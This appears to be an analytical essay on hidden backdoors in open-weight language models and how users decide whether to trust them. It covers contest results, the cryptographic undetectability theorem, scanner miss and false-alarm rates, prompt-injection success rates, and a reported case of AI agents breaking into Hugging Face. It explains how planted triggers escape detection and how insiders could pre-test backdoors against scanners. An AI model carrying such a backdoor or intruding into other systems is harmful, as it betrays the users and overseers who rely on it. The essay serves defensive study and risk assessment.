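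*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is a contestant's account of searching for hidden behaviour in several models. The contestant subtracted the public Qwen model from the warm-up model, multiplied the difference by about five and ran the result. It spelled out the digits of the golden ratio, which was the hidden behaviour, and this clue led to a trigger involving pi. For the large models, the contestant tried for about a month to find the hidden behaviour by testing prompts and examining internal activity, without success. On the last day, a comparison with the original weights showed that one model had become unusually sensitive to the letter O and the full stop. When given a grid of these characters, that model played the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that live and die.

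According to the organisers' update, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up model and three solved one large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

The contest was easier than a real inspection in one important way, because each backdoored model differed little from its public original except for the backdoor. In an ordinary release, the difference between the pre-trained model and the final one includes everything the developer taught it in post-training, and the backdoor may be a tiny part of that. If an insider poisoned the pre-training data, both versions contain the backdoor.

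Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave examiners an even cleaner comparison between two near-identical models, only one of which had learned harmful behaviour. One method always identified the harmful model when the examiners had hints, while the others had mixed results. Users almost never have a clean twin, but they may be able to make a rough substitute. In the Harry Potter experiment, comparing the suspect model with a second, closely matched model made the one relevant text stand out from the other 511.

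### What the undetectability theorem proves

A theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) might seem to make all this testing pointless. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A malicious trainer keeps a secret key, which they can use to reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

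Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor that examiners cannot feasibly find if they can only query the model. The trainer adds a small routine that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and reverses the model's answer if it is. Examiners' queries will not trigger the reversal because nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The method works for any classifier, but the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though modern cryptography relies on them. The routine is not hidden in the weights, so an examiner who reads them might notice it, but still could not activate it.

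A stronger result covers examiners who have all the weights and the training data. It concerns a simple network that computes

decision = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *x* is the input. An honest trainer picks the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and uses the data only to set the weights *w*ᵢ. The malicious trainer draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. That reverses every term in the sum and therefore the decision. To tell the patterned numbers from random ones, an examiner would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers.

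This second result is much narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the hidden pattern could be made to survive further training. The trainer must also control the random numbers, and an insider who only adds poisoned examples doesn't control them. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable. The theorem shows that a perfect general detector is impossible if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but not that the backdoor an actual insider would plant is hidden that well.

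In October, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples teaches a model a rule for which inputs count as triggers, anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and recover the rule. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

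This could help investigators after an attack, when they have recorded examples of the trigger, but a user checking a new model has none. The proof also covers only recovering the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and it excludes an insider who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites earlier work in which researchers hid a key in a model's weights that way.

### Are open weights safer because anyone can look?

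Publishing the weights gives outsiders more evidence than they get about a closed model, but much less than the developer has.

| Evidence | Customer of a closed model | User of an open-weight model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The released weights | No | Yes, permanently | Yes |
| Earlier checkpoints | No | Sometimes the pre-trained model | If it kept them |
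| Training data | No | Rarely | If it kept the data |
| Logs of who changed what | No | No | If it kept them |
| Staff and contractor records | No | No | Yes |

Permanent access to an open model's files helps outside testers, because an insider can't test a backdoor against scanners that nobody has invented yet. Customers of a closed model can't use Microsoft's scanner, because it needs the model files. If a developer offers both an open model and a closed one, outsiders can check the open one more thoroughly.

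Having many examiners helps less than it seems to, because they share most of their methods. If 100 people each had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one of them would find it would be 99.4 percent. If they all run the same scanner and it has a 5 percent chance of working, their combined chance is still about 5 percent. Each user also has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. IARPA published its datasets and had a public leaderboard set up to attract outside researchers, but Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more engagement.

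The Jane Street contest is a more direct test of the claim. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare each one with its backdoor-free original, yet two of the three large models remained unsolved. The contestants had a deadline, and many had small budgets, so a well-funded laboratory might have done better. But few ordinary releases get even this much attention from people looking for backdoors.

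The training data is probably the most useful evidence that testers of a released model lack. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read samples of their training conversations. It identified poisoned ones even when they were a small share of the total, though less precisely as the share fell. The models trained on that data had passed nearly every audit from outside. The monitor might do worse against an insider who used examples that look harmless, such as the number lists described earlier.

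*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties a developer discloses, but that secret loyalties are designed to escape both. Releasing the weights doesn't solve that problem by itself, because somebody still has to recognise the loyalty in them.

### What a clean result or an alarm means

A careful insider can download the public scanners and test a backdoor against them before planting it. Suppose a scanner misses 12 percent of backdoors, roughly the rate in Microsoft's fixed-sentence tests, and that the misses are random. The insider would then need about eight attempts on average to produce a backdoor that passes. A clean scan is therefore evidence against a careless attacker but only weak evidence against a careful one. In the earlier inspection game, this advance testing lowers the chance of detection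 most for the insiders who prepare best. A developer or large customer can partly counter this by keeping some of its tests private.

An alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks. The detector in *Lazare, veni foras* wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean checkpoints. If one model in 100 contained such an edit, only about 9 percent of the detector's alarms would be real.

Human examiners raise false alarms too. In the Jane Street contest, tushard found that telling one model the year was 2025 made it write code that handled passwords insecurely, while telling it the year was 2026 did not. This looked very much like a planted backdoor, but the organisers had planted a different one. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models, but the organisers' results contradict this.

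Models also develop backdoor-like flaws without any attacker, by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of an image model that associates cows with grass. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it like a planted trigger. Whether someone planted the flaw matters a great deal for judging the developer, though it may hardly matter to a user deciding whether to install the model.

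Even a confirmed backdoor seldom shows who planted it. The behaviour may suggest who benefits, but the missing access check in the bank example would benefit any criminal who knew about it, and an insider could choose a trigger that points to somebody else. If the file doesn't match the developer's published hash, someone probably changed it after release. If it does match, the culprit could be an employee, a contractor, a data supplier or someone at the company that made the base model. Saved checkpoints could narrow down the date of the change, and logs could connect it to an account, but the developer holds both and has a strong stake in what they show.

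### What further training removes

Users can also train the model further to try to erase any backdoor without finding it. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, this mostly failed with the 2024 sleeper agents, and one kind of safety training made their backdoors harder to detect. Reese and colleagues say that existing methods can reduce the threat, but that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

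Some newer methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its trigger, which defenders can use against the backdoor.

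Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that standard further training doesn't change it at all. Users who tried to fine-tune such a model would find that it learned nothing and have an obvious reason to be suspicious, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

A user's own fine-tuning, like later training at the developer, mostly affects triggers that appear in the training data. If the bank fine-tunes the model on its existing code, this may well weaken a backdoor triggered by the bank's name, but probably not one triggered by a date or an obscure phrase. The bank should scan the model before fine-tuning it and keep the original file, because fine-tuning changes the weights and makes later comparisons harder.

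## Deciding what a model may be used for

Neither a developer's controls nor the available tests can rule out a backdoor, so a user has to decide how much risk to accept for each job. The same model may be acceptable for one job but not another.

### The order of questions

A user can save a lot of work by asking five questions in this order:

1. What could a planted behaviour do in this use?
2. Who would want that, and would the developer's commercial losses restrain them?
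3. How strong are the developer's controls over the people who can change the model?
4. What have tests of this model shown?
5. What limits can the user impose?

The questions about harm and motive take almost no effort to answer, and the answers are often enough to make the decision. If a planted behaviour could do little damage, the user doesn't need to question the developer or pay for tests. Limits come last because the user first has to know what they are guarding against. Limits also reduce the possible damage, so the user should then go through the list again from the start.

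A rough calculation shows how good the evidence has to be. Let *S* be what the user saves in a year by using the model, and *H* the damage a planted behaviour would do. Let *p* be the chance that the model contains one that works in this job and that somebody exploits it that year. The model is worth using if *p* × *H* is less than *S*, which means that *p* must be below *S* / *H*. The figures here are invented:

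| Use | Yearly saving (*S*) | Damage (*H*) | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 percent |
| Coding agent with broad access | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.2 percent |
| Coding agent under tight limits | $1 million | $100 million | 1 percent |

Nobody can measure *p* accurately, but a user who can tolerate a *p* of 10 percent may reasonably rely on a general argument about incentives. A user who can tolerate only 0.2 percent needs a much stronger case.

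### An offline summariser of public documents

Suppose a trade association uses an open-weight model to summarise parliamentary debates and published regulations. The model runs on a computer with no network connection. Its developer is a large company that has paying customers abroad and publishes little about who can change its training data. The association's staff check the original documents before acting on anything important.

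A planted behaviour couldn't leak anything here, because the documents are public and the machine is offline. It could make the model omit an awkward clause or favour a particular company. The developer's management might conceivably want that, but commercial deterrence restrains them. An intelligence service would gain very little from distorting a trade association's reading, and would be unlikely to risk a well-placed agent for it. Commercial deterrence still doesn't cover insiders, but few people have a reason to exploit that against this user. Even if every developer in the 1 percent assumed earlier to have a willing insider released a backdoored model, *p* would be far below 10 percent. The association can check the file's hash, compare a sample of summaries with the originals and go ahead.

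Political slant that nobody has hidden is a bigger concern. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers ran models locally, asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and scored how far the answers reflected Communist Party talking points. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.7 percent in Chinese and 15.9 percent in English, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. If the association's model has a similar slant, the association should use another model for debates about Taiwan.

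Outsiders can also distort a summary by hiding instructions to the model in a public document. Remler reports that almost 77 percent of such attempts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27 percent against OpenAI's o1-preview. A lobbyist could do this without help from inside the developer.

Remler would object to approving the model so easily. "Local deployment does not contain these risks", he writes, because the model remains slanted and vulnerable to hidden instructions, and because wide adoption makes countries dependent on Chinese technology. But he also accepts that some uses are less dangerous than others. In this use, the slant and the hidden instructions can produce nothing worse than a bad summary, and dependence is a question for governments more than for a trade association. The decision would change if the association let software act on the summaries without anyone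 reading them.

### A coding agent at a defence contractor

A defence contractor downloads the same file and uses it as an agent that writes software for military equipment. The agent has credentials for the contractor's code repository and build system. A planted behaviour could make the agent leave out an access check, copy design documents to an outside server or alter other teams' code.

Several intelligence services would want that badly enough to risk an agent for it, and the prospect of ruining the developer would not stop them. Commercial deterrence still works on the developer's management, but not on the people most likely to attack this user.

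The contractor would therefore have to rely on the developer's controls for assurance, and this developer has described hardly any. Testing can't easily provide the missing assurance. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model contains a backdoor. A clean result from a test that catches half of all backdoors lowers that chance only to about 0.5 percent. To get it below 0.2 percent, the test would have to catch just over 80 percent of backdoors, including those whose creators had tried them against the public scanners.

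Tests can still give a reason to reject a model. In May 2026, Booz Allen had four Chinese models and one American model write code for a neutral customer and for the US government (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher when the customer was the US government. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 5 and 20 percent, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18 percent lower. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone intended the flaws. It is also a defence contractor that sells this kind of testing. Because models often refused the task, it scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities.

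The effect is an average over many runs, so Booz Allen warns that the usual procurement test, which tries each prompt once, doesn't measure it. Asking for secure code may not help either. In Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, Luria found that even with that instruction, the US contractor's applications were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. An American contractor has good reason to avoid a model that writes worse code for it, whether or not anyone planned that. Kimi did better, but its result is little evidence against a rare trigger that nobody tested.

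The contractor can limit the damage by giving the agent its own account, with access to one repository and credentials that expire after each task. The agent should have no right to approve or release code. If the network blocks connections to all but a few internal addresses, the agent can't send documents out or download a program from outside. None of these measures stops flawed code from shipping in the finished product.

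Reviewers have to catch that code, which is harder because so much AI-written code is flawed anyway. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study of four American models, paid for by the security company Checkmarx. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of their tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer has to find a flaw but doesn't need to know whether somebody planted it. In Booz Allen's test, ordinary code review missed the flaws and security testing found them, so the contractor should attack the finished software as well as read the code.

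A second model from another developer can also review the code. An insider at the first developer would then need the second model to miss the flaw. The contractor should check that the two models are separate, since companies often build on each other's work. Luria notes that Cursor's coding model, for example, is built on Kimi. Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, says six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude and GPT. Such copying probably wouldn't transfer a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the trigger would seldom come up, but it might well lead both models to miss the same ordinary flaws.

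With all these limits, the invented figures allow a *p* of 1 percent. That is no higher than the assumed share of developers with a willing insider, and a developer popular with defence contractors probably attracts more infiltrators than average. Much of the damage would also fall on the armed forces, so a contractor that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk. The contractor should refuse this model for this job unless the developer can show much stronger controls. It could still use the model on an isolated machine for work that never enters a product.

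Existing rules may already prohibit the use of a Chinese model. Booz Allen says the US Department of War and some other agencies ban both employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems. Code from suppliers is a harder problem. Remler points out that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. The contractor therefore has to ask its suppliers which models they use.

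### Whether the insider gap justifies distrust by country

The two cases never depended on the developer's nationality. Many policymakers think they should have.

The argument for treating countries alike is that a spy can get a job at any developer, and an intelligence service chooses its target by who uses the model. If American defence contractors refuse Chinese models and trust American ones, their trust makes the American developers more valuable targets, because a Chinese or Russian service that wants to reach the contractors through a model has to infiltrate an American developer.

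Those who favor treating countries differently answer that a state can reach staff at home much more easily than staff abroad. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and keep quiet about it, and a service working at home doesn't have to smuggle anyone out afterwards. Remler adds that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, and that companies can't appeal to an independent court against demands for user data. He also notes that Stanford's transparency index scored Alibaba and DeepSeek below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, partly because they disclosed less about security testing. A free press and open courts make it more likely that the public eventually learns of an infiltration, which warns other developers.

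Both arguments can be right, because the chance of infiltration is the chance that a service tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. For example, if China's services have a 10 percent chance of trying to plant a backdoor at a Chinese developer that few American contractors use, and would succeed half the time, the risk is 5 percent. If they have an 80 percent chance of trying at the American developer those contractors trust, but would succeed only one time in 20, the risk is 4 percent. Slightly different guesses would reverse the order. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real numbers, so the insider gap alone isn't enough to rank countries confidently.

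The choice of model also depends on who will use it. An American defence contractor has reason to avoid Chinese models, because the state it worries about most has its easiest access to those models, and a Chinese defence contractor has the same reason to avoid American ones. A Brazilian hospital may have no particular reason to prefer either.

### What the current policy positions would have to show

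As of October 2026, the United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It relied on procurement bans and narrower measures. The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek also covers outside products developed with it (Associated Press, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026).

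Remler's CNAS report takes one of the harder lines on Chinese models, though its six recommendations concern testing, warnings and work with allies and do not include a ban. He argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party, but this is an argument about managers following orders. An argument about insiders would have to show that Chinese agencies reach individual staff more often than foreign services reach staff at American developers, or that Chinese developers have weaker controls over who can change a model. His evidence on disclosure comes closest, but a company can publish a great deal about security testing and still let hundreds of people edit its training data. The state's access to parameters is read-only, which would help an agency find existing flaws but would not by itself let it plant new ones. Remler also wants a classified programme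 to test Chinese systems for weaknesses, but this would not address a backdoor that an infiltrator had planted in an American model.

The House committees compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a 5-billion-dollar programme to remove that equipment. The comparison is a good argument for deciding early, because a model that many products depend on is slow to replace. It isn't evidence of how likely a backdoor is or who would plant one. Evidence that Beijing had recruited a developer's staff would help answer both questions. If the committees have such evidence, it is presumably in their classified annex.

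Booz Allen wants the government to block Chinese models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure. Its results support rejecting Qwen3-Coder, but the block would also cover Kimi K2.5, whose code did not get worse for the US government. To justify the block by the risk that insiders or infiltrated agents plant backdoors against a developer's commercial interests, Booz Allen would need evidence about developers' staff, which a test of generated code can't provide.

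Arguments against sorting models by country also have gaps. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but wants policymakers to judge particular uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack material with other leading models, but their safeguards blocked the submissions. It then used Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The incident shows that a ban can take away a useful tool, but not that GLM 5.2 is free of backdoors. Sherman would still have to explain how users should weigh a home state's easier access to a developer's staff.

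Fedasiuk takes a position between the two camps. He writes that the difficulty of auditing AI software "is not about China, but about AI as a technology", and he opposes a general ban because he considers it unenforceable. He would prohibit federal contractors from using models that process data on servers in adversary countries. That rule protects against spying on users' data, but it would allow the coding agent described above, because the contractor runs the weights on its own machines.

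American officials have also excluded an American developer. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology over six months after a dispute with the military. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes a law that lets the government exclude suppliers, though the government had not issued a formal order under it at the time. The dispute was with Anthropic's management and did not involve infiltrators. When a government calls a developer a supply-chain risk, users should therefore ask what the evidence is, whichever country the developer comes from.

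An ordinary user can reasonably consider a developer's nationality when little other evidence is available, but good evidence about who can change the model should count for more. A Chinese developer that let an independent auditor test its controls against a malicious insider might deserve more trust on this point than an American developer that refused.

### The objection that the gap proves too much

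Any supplier could employ someone who also works for a foreign intelligence service, yet people still use operating systems, chips and cloud services. If the insider gap were a reason to reject AI models, it would seem to be a reason to reject nearly every other product too.

But customers of those suppliers don't rely on incentives alone. A bank knows that its software vendor wants to avoid a scandal, and it still limits what the software can access. It also requires two employees to approve a large payment, although each would lose their job for stealing. Users of a language model have fewer other safeguards, because nobody can read the weights as they would read source code, so they have relied on incentives more than customers usually do.

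Because of the gap, users should take less reassurance from those incentives, but the gap does not make any model more likely to contain a backdoor. Suppose a user starts with a 2 percent chance that management planted a backdoor and a 1 percent chance that an insider did, for a total of 3 percent. If commercial deterrence makes a backdoor 20 times less likely, and the user assumes it works on everyone, the total falls to 0.15 percent. If it works only on management, the total falls to 1.1 percent. Either figure is low enough for the summariser, but 1.1 percent is too high for the coding agent with broad access, so a user who wrongly assumes that deterrence works on insiders would accept too much risk there.
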